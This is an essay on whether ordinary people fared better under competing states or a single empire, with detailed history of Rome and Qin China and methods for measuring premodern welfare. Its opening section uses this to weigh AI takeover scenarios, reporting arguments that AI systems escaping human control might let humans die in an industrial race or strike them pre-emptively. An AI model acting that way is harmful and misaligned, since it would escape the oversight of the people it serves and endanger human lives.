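# Ordinary people under rival states and under a single empire, and what their history suggests about rival or unified AI powers

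## What is being compared?

Since the eighteenth century, historians and economists have argued about whether ordinary people lived better under several states competing for power or under a single empire. Much of the evidence comes from ancient China, Rome, the Mongol Empire and Europe after Rome. Ordinary people, or commoners, here means everyone outside the ruling elite. Most were peasants, but the group also includes slaves and convicts where records of them survive. Few commoners chose their rulers, who lived off their grain and labour and used their sons as soldiers.

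The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could escape human control, so that developers could no longer predict or steer them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and judged this danger "weakly plausible", meaning that the studies lean towards it but have serious flaws as tests. If AI systems did escape control, would people fare worse among several AI powers (AI systems that control resources and force without answering to humans) or under a single one? Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adapts economic models of predatory government and concludes that people would do better among competitors, because they could move away from one that took too much. The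 model leaves out war between the competitors. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests instead that competition could be worse, because AIs locked in an industrial race might each find that keeping humans alive would set it back too much. According to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), one AI might also attack humans first to get ahead of another. These arguments all rest on reasoning about incentives, not on observed cases. History offers cases of rival and single powers, but their rulers were human and needed their subjects.

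### Rivalry, unification and the stages of an empire

Rivalry means that several states contend for the same region and none can dominate the rest. Unification brings those states under one ruler, usually by war. The comparison depends on the empire's stage, because an empire treats its subjects very differently over time. During conquest, it is destroying its rivals. Under settled rule, it taxes and polices people who no longer have another state to fight for. During collapse, it loses control of its provinces, often through civil war or invasion.

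Rome shows how much the stages can differ. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Walter Scheidel's book *Escape from Rome*, reports that the Roman Republic was at war in 291 of the 310 years between 410 and 101 BCE. In 225 BCE it had about 160,000 men under arms out of roughly 3 million people, or 5.3 percent of the population, including children. By 100 CE the emperors kept 360,000 soldiers for a population of about 60 million, or 0.6 percent. Conclusions about what Roman rule demanded of a peasant family would therefore be nearly opposite for the two dates.

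It is harder to decide whether the deaths in a war of conquest should count against rivalry or against empire. The state of Qin destroyed its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BCE and so created the first Chinese empire. One historian could attribute the deaths in those wars to rivalry, since they came in the last round of more than two centuries of fighting among the Warring States and required competing states. Another could attribute them to empire, because Qin was fighting to abolish its neighbours, and the peace after 221 BCE could not have come about in that form without the killing. This choice determines whether the empire's record begins with the end of a long war or with a massacre. The civil wars that followed Qin's fall, fifteen years after unification, raise the same difficulty because they were both the collapse of an empire and a contest among new rivals.

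No fact about the wars settles this, but a historian can report conquest, settled rule and collapse separately, so that no deaths are counted twice or missed between periods. It also helps to ask whose choice is being considered. A peasant living under rival states can't reach settled rule without first going through a conquest, which he may not survive. His great-granddaughter, born into the peace, only has to consider whether the empire should last.

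### Why peace could bring more people rather than richer ones

Even if settled rule brings peace, that peace may not have made commoners better off for most of history. The reason is the Malthusian equilibrium, named after the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, in which population growth has used up any gain in output and income per head has returned to its old level. *The Logic of the Malthusian*, a chapter by the economic historian Gregory Clark, starts from the observation that women before 1800 had on average 2.005 surviving children. Had the figure been even slightly higher for long, the world would have filled with people. In the Malthusian account, the standard of living held down the number of surviving children.

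A made-up valley shows the mechanism. Its 10,000 peasants are at war with their neighbours, and each has 12 sacks of grain a year. For every thousand people, 40 are born each year and 40 die, 35 from hunger and disease and 5 from violence. An emperor then conquers the whole region, and the killing stops. Deaths drop to 35 per thousand, births stay at 40, and the population starts to grow by half a percent a year.

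The land does not grow with it. Extra hands bring in extra grain, but each pair adds less than the last; say that the harvest rises with the square root of the population. Grain per head therefore falls. Say also that every sack a person loses adds 2.5 deaths per thousand from hunger and disease. Growth stops when those deaths have climbed to 40 per thousand, which happens at 10 sacks a head. By then the valley has 14,400 people, who harvest 144,000 sacks where 10,000 people used to harvest 120,000. (In the full model births also fall as people get poorer, which softens the decline without reversing it.)

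So peace has left each peasant with a sixth less to eat. It has not lengthened lives either. Births and deaths are both steady at 40 per thousand before the conquest and after the adjustment, so life expectancy at birth is 25 years in both periods. Several generations in between do gain, because nobody raids the valley and grain per head falls slowly. With these numbers, it takes about fifty years to drop from 12 sacks to 11.

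In his lecture notes *Malthusian History Not Static*, the economist Brad DeLong makes the same argument about ancient Greece and Rome. When fewer people die by violence, a population can maintain its size on a poorer diet, so the long-run standard of living falls. He adds that peace encourages people to build and to improve land, and in his model this investment also ends up supporting more people.

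If the emperor takes 2 sacks a head from the valley at peace, each peasant is left with 8, and deaths outnumber births. The population shrinks to 10,000, at which point each person grows 12 sacks, hands over 2 and again keeps 10. In the long run, the tax leaves the valley with 4,400 fewer people. Those who remain eat the same as before, even though output per head is a fifth higher than it would be without the tax. Likewise, in DeLong's equations, if an elite takes half of everything, average output has to be twice what the population needs to sustain itself. Output per head can therefore rise because rulers take more.

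*Malthusian Dynamism and the Rise of Europe*, by Voigtländer and Voth, cites a test of the model by the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor. As the model predicts, regions with better soil and an earlier start in farming had denser populations up to 1500, but not higher incomes per head. Incomes still differed between regions. Voigtländer and Voth's *Gifts of Mars* (2013) puts European incomes in 1500 at twice those of Africa and a third above those of most of Asia, and attributes the gap to Europe's constant wars after 1350.

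### Average and total welfare

Whether peace was good for the valley depends on whether we measure average or total welfare. Average welfare is how well a typical living person does, and by that standard peace made things worse, since 12 sacks became 10. Total welfare also counts how many people there are. The valley has 4,400 more inhabitants, and if their lives are worth living, that is a gain the average doesn't measure.

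Even total welfare is not always higher in the larger population. Suppose that a life on 4 sacks is barely worth living and that only the grain above that line adds to welfare. Total welfare is then 80,000 in the valley at war (10,000 people with 8 sacks to spare) and 86,400 in the valley at peace. If the line is 8 sacks instead, the valley at war has the higher total, 40,000 against 28,800. The ranking changes when the line is at about five and a half sacks, and historians cannot establish from the evidence where the line lies.

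Clark judges by the average, and in *A Farewell to Alms* he accepts the implication that war, disorder and bad sanitation "were the friends of mankind before 1800", because they kept populations down and material living standards up. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2007) that the Malthusian model implies nothing so bizarre. The valley suggests how both men can start from the same model and reach different conclusions. The peasants at war eat more, but 50 of them die by violence every year, and their rations are larger because those deaths keep the valley less crowded. A rise in average welfare that comes from other people's deaths is a survivor effect, and it counts as a benefit to mankind only if we leave out the people who died.

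A single measure can therefore mislead in either direction. Tall skeletons and high wages may come from a region where war or plague had thinned the population, and a crowded province of short people may have been peaceful. After working through the Greek case, DeLong declines to say whether the Aegean was a better place to live in 350 BCE than in 950 BCE. That caution seems right for a judgement based on averages alone.

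### Three positions

The case for empire is that it brings peace and low taxes. DeLong quotes the orator Aelius Aristides, who flattered the emperor Antoninus Pius in the second century by telling him that no city or empire had ever equalled Rome. The argument for low taxes is that rivals have to match each other's armies, whereas a ruler without rivals needs only enough soldiers to guard the frontier and put down revolts. Koyama's estimates mostly fit this. Qing China in 1700 kept about 0.5 percent of its people under arms, close to the Roman figure for 100 CE, while England and France each reached about 2 percent in 1695, Prussia 4 percent in 1750 and Sweden 8.5 percent in 1707. England in 1600 is an exception, with only 0.45 percent under arms and no empire to protect it. A small army also makes low taxes possible without guaranteeing them, since an emperor could spend the savings on palaces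 instead.

The case for rivalry, which usually starts with Montesquieu and David Hume, holds that competition restrains rulers and spurs growth. European kings were too weak to tax at will, so they bargained with their nobles, and parliaments grew out of that bargaining. A thinker persecuted by one prince could move to another's lands. Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019), the most thorough modern version of the case, traces modern economic growth to the failure of every attempt to rebuild the Roman Empire in Europe. Growth is central to the argument because nothing else could permanently break the Malthusian equilibrium. Koyama, who largely agrees with Scheidel, concedes that nobody can yet quantify how much political division mattered, and that much of divided Europe stayed poorer than the most advanced Asian societies for centuries. If rivalry helped commoners, it helped the distant descendants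 of the peasants who had lived through its wars. Koyama also notes that war was more common in Europe than in China, but that the most devastating premodern wars were Chinese.

Other writers reject the choice between empire and rival states. They think both were predatory, and that commoners did best where states were weak or absent. The political scientist James C. Scott made this case about the earliest states, and Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, has extended it to the fall of empires. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* offers some support. He distinguishes people getting "richer and more powerful" from people getting better off, and guesses that the move from nomadic to settled life brought formal hierarchy and more slavery, and perhaps doubled the rate of violent death, with no clear early benefit for the average person. But he is comparing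 foragers with settled societies, so his comparison does not show that farmers, tied to their fields and stored grain, were safer when their government collapsed.

### Why the cases are hard to compare

Ideally, we would measure the effect of unification by unifying a hundred regions at random and leaving another hundred divided. But there have been only a handful of large empires, and each arose only once under its particular conditions. As Koyama says of questions this large, "there is no control group". Scheidel instead imagines the smallest change that could have sent events another way and asks what would have followed, a method that Koyama regards as more art than science. Scholars have also worked out the contrast between Europe and China in far more detail than anything about India or the Middle East.

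Climate and disease changed while the empires rose and fell. Rome expanded during a spell of unusually warm, wet and predictable Mediterranean weather, so some of the good harvests under Roman rule may have had nothing to do with Roman government. Good harvests may even have helped Rome to conquer. DeLong lists three great plagues, which began in 165, 249 and 541 and each killed about a quarter of the empire's population. By Malthusian reasoning, such a plague should leave the survivors with more land and better food. If skeletons from the following decades look healthier, the cause could be a weaker state that took less from people, or the fall in population.

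The surviving accounts also depend on who wrote them and why. Aristides was a professional speaker with the emperor in the audience. DeLong points out that the four early emperors with the worst reputations, Domitian, Commodus, Caligula and Nero, all met violent ends and were followed by men with good reason to blacken their names, while most of the "good" ones had handed power to heirs they chose themselves. Peasants left almost no accounts, favorable or hostile. Karnofsky found systematic records good enough to estimate even a homicide rate only from about 1300, and only for a few European countries. Chinese dynasties counted their people much earlier, but they did it to tax households and call up men, and a family that hid from the census vanished from the records just like one that had died.

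## How can the welfare of premodern people be measured?

Historians have no accounts by the peasants themselves, so they estimate how peasants lived from the length of their bones, the marks of illness and injury on their skeletons, the wages of those who earned any, and the lists officials drew up to tax them. Any of these can suggest that life improved when it did not.

### Bone length and height

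Children who go hungry or are often ill grow less, because their bodies need the energy to stay alive and fight infection. Unless they catch up later, they end up shorter than their genes would have allowed. Genetic differences in height mostly average out in a large group, so when a population's mean height changes over a few generations, economic historians usually infer a change in childhood nutrition and health, which they call the biological standard of living.

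Records of the heights of soldiers and convicts begin only in the eighteenth century. For earlier periods, archaeologists rely on skeletons. Few are complete enough to measure from head to heel, so archaeologists measure a long bone from the arm or leg and use a formula to estimate height from its length. Anatomists derived these formulas from more recent people by working out how height increases with the length of each bone.

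Estimating height from bone length with modern formulas only works if ancient people had the same body proportions as modern people. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that in the modern population the thigh bone makes up a quarter of a person's height and the shin bone a fifth. An archaeologist digs up a Roman man with a thigh bone of 42 cm and a shin bone of 35 cm. The thigh bone implies a height of 168 cm and the shin bone 175 cm, so his proportions must have differed from the modern ones. We can tell this without knowing his actual height, because his thigh bone is 1.2 times as long as his shin bone, and the modern ratio is 1.25.

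*The relation between stature and long bone length in the Roman Empire* (Klein Goldewijk and Jacobs 2013) tested whether more than 10,000 people from the Roman Empire had the limb proportions implied by the most popular formulas for estimating height from bones. The ratio of the thigh bone to the other long bones differed significantly from those the formulas imply. The paper therefore recommends comparing bone lengths directly instead of converting them to height.

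The choice of formula has affected how tall historians think Romans were. *Skeletons in the cupboard?* (Flohr 2018) describes a dispute between the historian Geoffrey Kron, who puts the average man in Roman Italy at 168.3 cm, and scholars who think Romans were shorter. Much of the gap comes from the formulas. One widely used set has separate versions for "whites" and "blacks", and scholars have differed over which version they apply to Romans.

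Researchers who compare bone lengths directly have to choose which bones to use. Thigh bones survive most often and shin bones vary most in length, but using either alone would waste the data from other bones. In *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) combined four bones: the thigh bone, the shin bone, the upper arm bone and the radius in the forearm. They expressed each length as a number of standard deviations from the average for that bone, then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a hidden variable behind measurements that rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for most of the variation and correlated at about 0.97 with each of the four bones. They interpret this factor as the biological standard of living. That is plausible, but genes that make people taller would also lengthen all four bones. Because the scores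 have no unit, they can be used to rank periods but not to give the difference in centimetres.

Imprecise dating is another weakness. Jongman and colleagues grouped people by half-century of birth, and where a cemetery was hard to date they spread its skeletons over a longer period, which smooths out sudden changes. If a conquest starved children for ten years, the average could fail to show it. Adults also keep the height they reached in their youth, so if soldiers drove a man of 40 off his land, his bones would be no shorter. Bone length is therefore a better measure of welfare over long periods of settled rule than during conquest or collapse.

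Even when average height really changed, it is hard to tell why. Englishmen averaged 173 to 174 cm between 1400 and the mid-seventeenth century but only about 169 cm by the late 1600s, even though wages grew after 1650, according to the University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman’s average height over 2000 years* (2017), a summary of research led by Gregori Galofré-Vilà. The researchers suggest that people worked more days in worse conditions, and that inequality may have risen. In the Roman case, Jongman and colleagues found that bones were shortest when diets were best, and attribute this to infectious disease. Migration may also affect average height. People in Britain became taller between about 350 and 550, but immigrants from the continent may have brought different genes, and there is not yet enough DNA evidence to decide.

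The skeletons archaeologists find may not represent the whole population. Archaeologists mostly dig where someone wants to build a railway or a shopping centre, and large cemeteries near towns are easier to find than a few graves beside a farm. Flohr points out that most people lived in the countryside and barely appear in the Roman evidence. He also criticises a well-known study of Italian heights in which 159 of the 284 skeletons from the imperial period came from around the city of Rome. In its medieval sample, 73 percent came from Tuscany and only 2 percent from Rome. If the medieval skeletons are taller, Italians may have grown taller over time, or the study may just have compared a crowded metropolis with Tuscany.

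Cremation may also have removed better-off people from the sample. Many Romans cremated their dead between the third century BCE and the first century CE, and wealthy families may have done so more often. The people whose skeletons remain would then have been poorer and shorter than the average Roman. Jongman and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the decline in their scores but doubt that it explains all of it. They cannot check because excavation reports rarely give the social status of the dead.

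### How deaths can raise the average

Suppose a village has 100 adults, 60 of them 160 cm tall and 40 of them 170 cm. Their average height is 164 cm. A famine then kills 30 of the shorter people, perhaps because they were poorer and already underfed. The average height of the 70 survivors is 165.7 cm, though nobody has grown.

This is the simplest form of the survivor effect, in which deaths change who is left to measure. Deaths can also make the survivors better off, because the 70 survivors have more land each and their children may eat better and grow taller than their parents did. Birth dates can sometimes distinguish these two effects. Selection raises the average height of people who were already adults when the famine came, whereas better food can only make people taller if they were still growing. But groups that span fifty years of births are usually too broad for this test.

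Archaeologists face a further difficulty because they measure only the dead. The famine graves hold 30 people with an average height of 160 cm, which makes the village look shorter than it was. The survivors, who die over the following decades, average 165.7 cm. Someone who compared the two groups of graves would see a gain of almost 6 cm, even though no adult's height had changed.

### Lesions, teeth and healed injuries

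Illness and hunger can leave marks, called lesions, on a skeleton. Common ones are porous patches in the eye sockets and skull, and layers of new bone on the surface of the shin. In teeth, hunger or fever in early childhood can interrupt the growth of the enamel and leave a visible groove. The groove stays for life because enamel never renews itself, whereas bone rebuilds itself constantly and can lose its marks. Fractures with rounded edges had begun to heal before the person died, while sharp edges suggest the injury happened around the time of death. Researchers usually report the share of skeletons in a cemetery that have each mark.

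Wood, Milner and colleagues (1992) argued in *The Osteological Paradox* that a cemetery whose skeletons have more lesions can belong to the healthier population. Bone takes weeks or months to react to a disease, so a lesion shows that the person lived long enough to form one.

Suppose the same disease strikes 100 children in a hungry village and 100 in a well-fed one. In the hungry village, 60 die before their bones can react, and the other 40 recover with bone lesions that last for life. In the well-fed village, only 20 die, and 80 recover with lesions. Once everyone has died, 40 percent of the skeletons from the hungry village have lesions, compared with 80 percent from the well-fed one. A third village that the disease never reached has none. An archaeologist who looked only at lesions would rank the well-fed village last, even though its children were twice as likely to survive the disease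 as those in the hungry village.

Two conditions produce this result. People differ in how easily they fall ill and die, in ways their skeletons don't show (hidden heterogeneity). Those who die at a given age also tend to be frailer than others of that age (selective mortality), so the skeletons of people who died at 20 poorly represent the 20-year-olds who survived.

The paradox also applies to changes in population size. Suppose half of all babies die in infancy and everyone else dies at 50, so life expectancy at birth is 25. If there were 800 births fifty years ago and 1,000 this year, then 500 infants and 400 adults die this year, and their average age at death is only about 22, even though life expectancy is still 25. Peace that allowed a population to grow could therefore make the people in its cemetery look less healthy.

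Injuries have the same problem. A healed skull fracture belongs to someone who survived the blow, so a switch to deadlier weapons could reduce the number of healed fractures. A stab wound in the stomach may leave no mark on bone, and a peasant who died on a distant campaign is missing from his village cemetery. Comparisons of violence based on skull injuries have to allow for these gaps.

Archaeologists have known about the paradox for more than thirty years. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, find that the most common response is to mention it in a sentence or two and then interpret lesions in the old way. Researchers also mention it more often when their results surprise them. This is a problem for the debate about empires, because a finding that fits a researcher's view of an empire may get less scrutiny than one that doesn't.

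One of the more useful replies is to compare lesions with age at death. In the hungry village, the people without lesions died as children, so lesions are associated with a longer life. In the village the disease never reached, people without lesions lived to old age. McFadden and colleagues describe a study of Ancestral Puebloans, from what is now the southwestern United States, in which people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. In a study of children from medieval Ireland, by contrast, those with more skeletal marks survived longer. The same kinds of marks can indicate weakness in one population and resilience in another.

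It also helps to count active and healed lesions separately, because a combined count mixes people who were still ill when they died with people who had recovered from an illness. In medieval London, people whose shin lesions were active at death had lower survivorship than their peers, while people with healed lesions had higher survivorship.

Some researchers add up many skeletal marks to get one frailty score. One such index, first applied to skeletons from medieval London, used 13 marks, but later work found that adults with the lowest and highest scores both had a raised risk of death. A newer method includes only the marks that predict early death in a particular cemetery. This makes the score more meaningful there but harder to compare with scores from elsewhere, which is a problem because comparing empires with rival states requires results from many places.

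The newest proposal is to simulate villages on a computer. Each simulated person falls ill, recovers or dies according to rules that the researcher sets, and the program records what the cemetery would look like. Researchers can run it with many different rules to find out how many kinds of village would leave the same graves as a real one. If most of those simulated villages were hungry, that would be evidence that the real village was hungry too. But the model can only test explanations that researchers build into it.

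For our question, a study that reports only the percentage of skeletons with lesions should count for little. Studies that also give ages at death and distinguish healed lesions from active ones deserve more weight.

### Real wages

A real wage is what a day's pay can buy. To compare wages across centuries with different coins, economic historians price a basket of the goods that keep one adult alive for a year, such as grain, beans, oil, cloth and fuel. They then divide a family's yearly income by the cost of the baskets it needs. The result is the welfare ratio, and a value of 1 means the family can just about subsist.

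If a labourer earns 8 coins a day and works 250 days a year, he makes 2,000 coins. If his family needs three baskets at 500 coins each, the welfare ratio is 2,000 divided by 1,500, or 1.33. If he finds work on only 180 days, it falls to 0.96, and he can no longer afford all three baskets. Old documents often give the daily rate without the number of days worked, so historians have to assume a number, and in this example their assumption determines whether the family's estimated income covers its needs. Income can also rise because people work more days, and a labourer who earns more by giving up his days of rest may be no better off.

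The economist Robert Allen calculated a welfare ratio for the Roman Empire from an edict the emperor Diocletian issued in 301, and found that families lived only just above subsistence. Jongman and colleagues, who report his result, call Roman wage data "not very good, to put it mildly". Actual prices may also have been higher or lower than the legal maximums in the edict.

Where wage records are missing, historians can use slave prices instead. The economist Evsey Domar argued that a buyer will pay for a slave's total future earnings minus the cost of keeping him alive. Slave prices should therefore indicate how far free wages exceeded subsistence. Inscriptions at Delphi in Greece record about 800 prices at which slaves gained their freedom, and by the late first century BCE these prices had reached the equivalent of about 7,000 kg of wheat. Jongman and colleagues infer that free labourers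 earned about four times subsistence.

That estimate depends heavily on the return that slave owners expected. If an owner expected 10 percent a year, a price of 7,000 kg implies a yearly surplus of 700 kg. Adding 250 kg for upkeep gives a free wage of 950 kg, or 3.8 times subsistence. If he expected 5 percent, the wage is 600 kg, or 2.4 times subsistence. (The returns and the upkeep are illustrative.) Slaves who could buy their freedom may also have been unusually skilled. The method also treats a high slave price as evidence that workers were well off, though the slave received none of the surplus.

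The most serious limitation of wage records is that most peasants and slaves earned no wages. Peasants ate what they grew and handed over part of it as rent or tax, slaves received food and shelter, and people who did corvée worked for the state without pay. Wages are still some evidence of how peasants fared, because a tenant who could earn good money elsewhere could bargain harder over his rent, provided he was free to leave. Suppose a plague makes workers scarce in a district with 90 tenant families and 10 families of hired labourers. The labourers' pay doubles, and the landlords respond by forbidding their tenants to move. Judged by the wage records, workers would seem better off than ever, even though nine in ten families had lost the freedom to move.

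### Censuses

A census records only the registered population, meaning the people whom the state managed to count. It misses families who hid from tax collectors and recruiters, so it may not show whether a population actually grew under an empire or shrank when the empire collapsed.

A province might have 10,000 registered families before a civil war and only 6,000 after it. Of the missing 4,000, perhaps 1,000 died, 1,500 fled across the border, and 1,500 put themselves under a powerful landlord who keeps them off the tax rolls in return for rent. The count has fallen by 40 percent, but only 10 percent of the families have died. The best-known case is the steep fall in the Tang dynasty's census in eighth-century China, where historians have to separate deaths from families who fled or went unregistered.

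Census figures can also overstate population growth. When a strong new government sends officials into villages that nobody had counted before, the registered population rises even if the actual population doesn't. Since unification often brings more officials and collapse drives them out, raw census figures tend to make empires look better than they were. The figures are least reliable during wars of conquest and civil wars, when we would most like to know how many people died.

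A change in who was counted can distort population estimates even more. If one census lists a million adult men and the next lists a million people of every age and sex, the population has fallen by about two thirds even though the totals are identical. No Roman census documents survive outside Egypt. For Roman Italy, only some totals from the second and first centuries BCE survive, in the works of ancient writers. According to Jongman and colleagues, scholars have disagreed for a century about whom those totals included and whether the rules changed.

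Archaeologists can check population trends without relying on tax officials. They walk across fields collecting broken pottery from the surface, use it to work out how many farms and villages existed in each period, and multiply by an assumed number of inhabitants for each. The dates are often vague. One common type of pottery covers the whole period from 100 to 250, so archaeologists can't use it to tell precisely what happened when an epidemic struck in 165. A poor family that stopped buying datable pottery could also disappear from the survey while still living on the same farm.

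### Which measure answers which question?

| Measure | Question it can help answer | Who is missing | What can look like an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone length | Were children better fed and healthier than in another period? | People whose families cremated them, and most country people | Shorter people die, or taller people move in |
| Lesions and teeth | Did illness or hunger leave survivors weaker? | People who died before their bones reacted | A disease kills faster, so fewer people form lesions |
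| Healed injuries | How often did people survive a broken bone? | Victims of flesh wounds and soldiers who died far away | Weapons become deadlier, so fewer injuries heal |
| Real wages | How much could a hired labourer buy? | Most peasants, and slaves | Daily pay rises while days of work become scarcer |
| Census counts | How many people could the state tax and call up? | Families in hiding and groups the state didn't count | Officials find families who used to hide |

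None of these measures records fear, servitude or dignity. A slave who ate well as a child, escaped serious illness and never broke a bone would have left a skeleton that suggested prosperity, even if his owner had sold his children.

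## Were Chinese commoners better off under the Warring States or under Qin and Han?

The Warring States period lasted from about 453 BCE until 221 BCE, when Qin, the westernmost of the large kingdoms around the Yellow and Yangzi rivers, finished conquering the others. Rebels soon overthrew Qin, and the Han dynasty reunited the country in 202 BCE. Chinese histories traditionally portray Qin as a tyranny and the early Han as a relief from it.

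For two thousand years that judgement rested mostly on Han authors. Since the 1970s, archaeologists have found laws and office records that Qin and early Han officials wrote on strips of bamboo and wood. Important caches come from a Qin tomb at Shuihudi, a well in the Qin garrison town of Liye, and an early Han tomb at Zhangjiashan. The Yuelu Academy in Hunan holds another collection of Qin laws and legal cases. Historians can now compare what Han authors wrote about Qin with what Qin officials demanded.

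### Registers, land and ranks

Rival kings needed more grain and soldiers than their aristocrats would hand over. *Making Use of the Land* (Lander 2022) explains that they responded by breaking up aristocratic estates and large kin groups into small families that each owed taxes, corvée and military service directly to the state. All the competing states did this, but good records survive only for Qin, so we know much less about what peasants in Chu or Qi endured.

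The system depended on household registers. Qin officials listed every member of a household, including the children, who were future taxpayers and soldiers. In 231 BCE, just before the final wars, the king also ordered adult men to register their ages. Jin (2026), in *Economic Institutions in the Qin and Han Dynasties*, quotes a Shuihudi statute that fined a man two suits of armour for falsely claiming to be old enough for exemption from service. It also fined the village chief for failing to report the lie, fined each household in the neighbourhood one shield, and banished them all. Neighbours therefore had good reason to inform on each other.

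Qin offered rewards as well. The reformer Shang Yang, whom Qin executed in 338 BCE, promoted a system in which soldiers earned ranks by fighting. Later writers report that Qin awarded these ranks by the number of enemy heads a man took. Each promotion brought privileges, including farmland. Sons had to earn their own ranks, so a peasant could rise in a way the old aristocratic order had not allowed. Qin also promised about eleven acres to households with no rank. Lander suspects that some people liked this arrangement, though no source records what commoners thought of it.

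Farms could be smaller than promised. According to a Liye record from 212 BCE, 152 households in one township were cultivating 5,295 *mu*, or about four acres per household. The township was on the frontier, where families may not yet have cleared all the land they were entitled to.

### How many people did Qin's wars kill?

The most notorious killing took place at Changping in 260 BCE. Qin's general Bai Qi surrounded Zhao's army, cut off its food for several weeks, and then killed the soldiers who surrendered, supposedly 400,000 of them. Including deaths earlier in the campaign, the recorded total is 450,000.

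According to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, more than 1.5 million of Qin's enemies died in major battles between 356 and 236 BCE. The passage seems to come from a 2005 book by the political scientist Victoria Hui. The total is a modern sum of separate battle reports, and no ancient author gives it. The nineteen entries with a definite number add up to 1,504,000, and four years account for almost two thirds of that: 240,000 dead in 293 BCE, 150,000 in 273, 450,000 in 260 and 130,000 in 256.

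The total of 1,504,000 excludes Chu's losses in 279 BCE, which the article gives only as "several hundreds of thousands" of soldiers and civilians. It also excludes Qin's own dead. Because it stops before the final wars of 230 to 221 BCE, it covers the later part of the rivalry between the states but not the last stage of the conquest.

A year-by-year count by the historian Jian Bozan, reproduced on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, adds up to a similar total, 1.4 million. But the two lists differ in their entries, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Jian gives 80,000 Wei dead in 331 BCE, where the other list has 45,000 a year later, apparently for the same campaign. He also leaves out 82,000 deaths in 317 and includes 100,000 in 234.

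Both lists depend on ancient numbers that people had a motive to inflate. Qin based rewards on battle deaths, so the historian Mark Edward Lewis thinks the figures are probably biased upwards. If officers claimed heads that nobody had taken, fewer people died than the records suggest. But if soldiers killed farmers and passed off their heads as those of enemy troops, the number of deaths could be right even though many of the dead were civilians. Qiao Zhou, a scholar of the third century CE, claimed that Qin's troops slaughtered men and women of all ages after each victory to earn rewards, but he was writing more than 400 years later.

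Better-recorded wars also give reason to be cautious about these death tolls. The sinologist Brooks notes that Confederate casualties, including the wounded, were 24 percent of the army at Shiloh and 30 percent at Gettysburg, two of the bloodiest battles of the American Civil War. If Han and Wei (this Han was a kingdom, unrelated to the later dynasty) had lost 30 percent of their men in 293 BCE, 240,000 dead would imply an army of 800,000. But a massacre of prisoners can kill a much larger share, and *War and Peace*, a chapter on the warfare of the period, describes Qin as increasingly willing to massacre armies that surrendered.

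Several historians accept that the numbers could be roughly right. Cho-yun Hsu calls the 400,000 at Changping "not necessarily incredible", and Ralph Sawyer points out that states facing extinction could mobilise a very high percentage of their men. Even Lewis thinks the figures fit what we know about the growth of armies. Excavations have confirmed a great battle at Changping but have not found a grave for 400,000 men. Sixth Tone (2020) reported that farmers nearby had found a layer of bones 0.6 metres thick and over 20 metres long, which experts thought might come from the battle. A layer that size could hold many victims but still far fewer than the recorded number.

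The total of 1.5 million depends partly on the figure for Changping, but it is large even without that battle. If only 100,000 men died there, the total falls to about 1.15 million. If every figure in the list is three times too high, the battles still killed about 500,000 people. But we should not accept the claim by Huangfu Mi, another writer of the third century CE, that Qin's conquests killed or wounded two thirds of a population of more than ten million.

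### Did the war machine stand down after 221 BCE?

Unification ended the wars among the seven kingdoms, and Qin began to disarm the people it had conquered. In an order from Liye dated 220 BCE, the governor told his officials how to move weapons from the southern region of Dongting to the capital area. They were to use convicts, bond servants and debtors as porters first, because it was the growing season and he did not want to call up the peasants.

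But the First Emperor soon sent his armies south as far as the sea and against the herding peoples of the northern steppe. In *The Reformation of Social Order in the Qin Empire*, Tong (2023) describes these campaigns as a "civilizing mission" to extend Qin's social order to the ends of the known world. In the north, hundreds of thousands of soldiers, convicts and corvée labourers spent a decade joining up and extending old walls to make the first Great Wall. Others dug canals and built roads for troops and messengers.

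The Han historian Sima Qian wrote in the *Shiji* that Qin also put 700,000 convicts to work on a palace and the emperor's tomb. Lander finds this plausible because the foundations of the unfinished palace measure 1,270 by 426 metres. If the empire had 20 million subjects, 700,000 workers would be 3.5 percent of them, not counting the soldiers and wall builders.

Some of the tomb workers may have come from far away. Ma, Fuller and colleagues (2016) measured carbon and nitrogen isotopes in their bones in *Tracing the locality of prisoners and workers at the Mausoleum of Qin Shi Huang*. Millet, the northern staple, and rice, the southern one, leave different carbon signatures in bone, which can hint at where a person had lived. Their map marks the former kingdom of Chu, to the south, as a possible origin.

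### Corvée and convict labour

Qin law did protect peasants from some demands. A corvée statute in the Yuelu collection required officials to call up richer people during the growing season and the poor only when farm work was slack. If a worker's parent, grandparent, wife or child died, officials had to send him home for the funeral, but he had to make up the days afterwards.

Convicts did much of the work instead, and people could easily become convicts. Qin often replaced mutilation with a fine of 12,500 coins for someone who would have lost a foot, or 10,000 for someone who would have lost a nose. Those who could not pay worked off the debt at eight coins a day, so the larger fine took 1,563 days, more than four years without a day off. People could also end up in state service for nonviolent offences. Jin cites a Liye case in which a commoner got four years of frontier garrison duty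 for marrying a merchant's daughter.

One inspection list from a granary office shows how officials regarded these workers. It has entries for pigs and dogs that had died or escaped, for "laborer-servants" who had died or escaped, and for the offspring of both. We can't compare the number of deaths before and after unification. Battle deaths entered the histories because soldiers earned rewards by proving that they had killed someone. Officials had no similar incentive to record the deaths of convicts working on the Great Wall, and no reliable total survives. Killing probably did fall after 221 BCE, but the records exaggerate the decline.

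### Forced resettlement

Qin forced large numbers of people to move. Barbieri-Low (2019), in *Coerced Migration and Resettlement in the Qin Imperial Expansion*, describes how it emptied conquered cities and refilled them with pardoned criminals, sent captives to clear farmland as slaves, and exiled rich ironmasters to the edges of the empire. He cites Sima Qian for a figure of more than a million people moved to the northern and southern frontiers between 213 and 210 BCE.

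Some of the numbers behind such estimates are uncertain. The figure of 500,000 settlers in the south comes from a later commentator on the *Shiji*. A modern historian calculated the figure of 320,000 for the northern frontier by multiplying the number of new counties by an average size. Sima Qian does report that Qin moved 30,000 households in another operation, but these people each received a higher rank, which was some compensation for the move.

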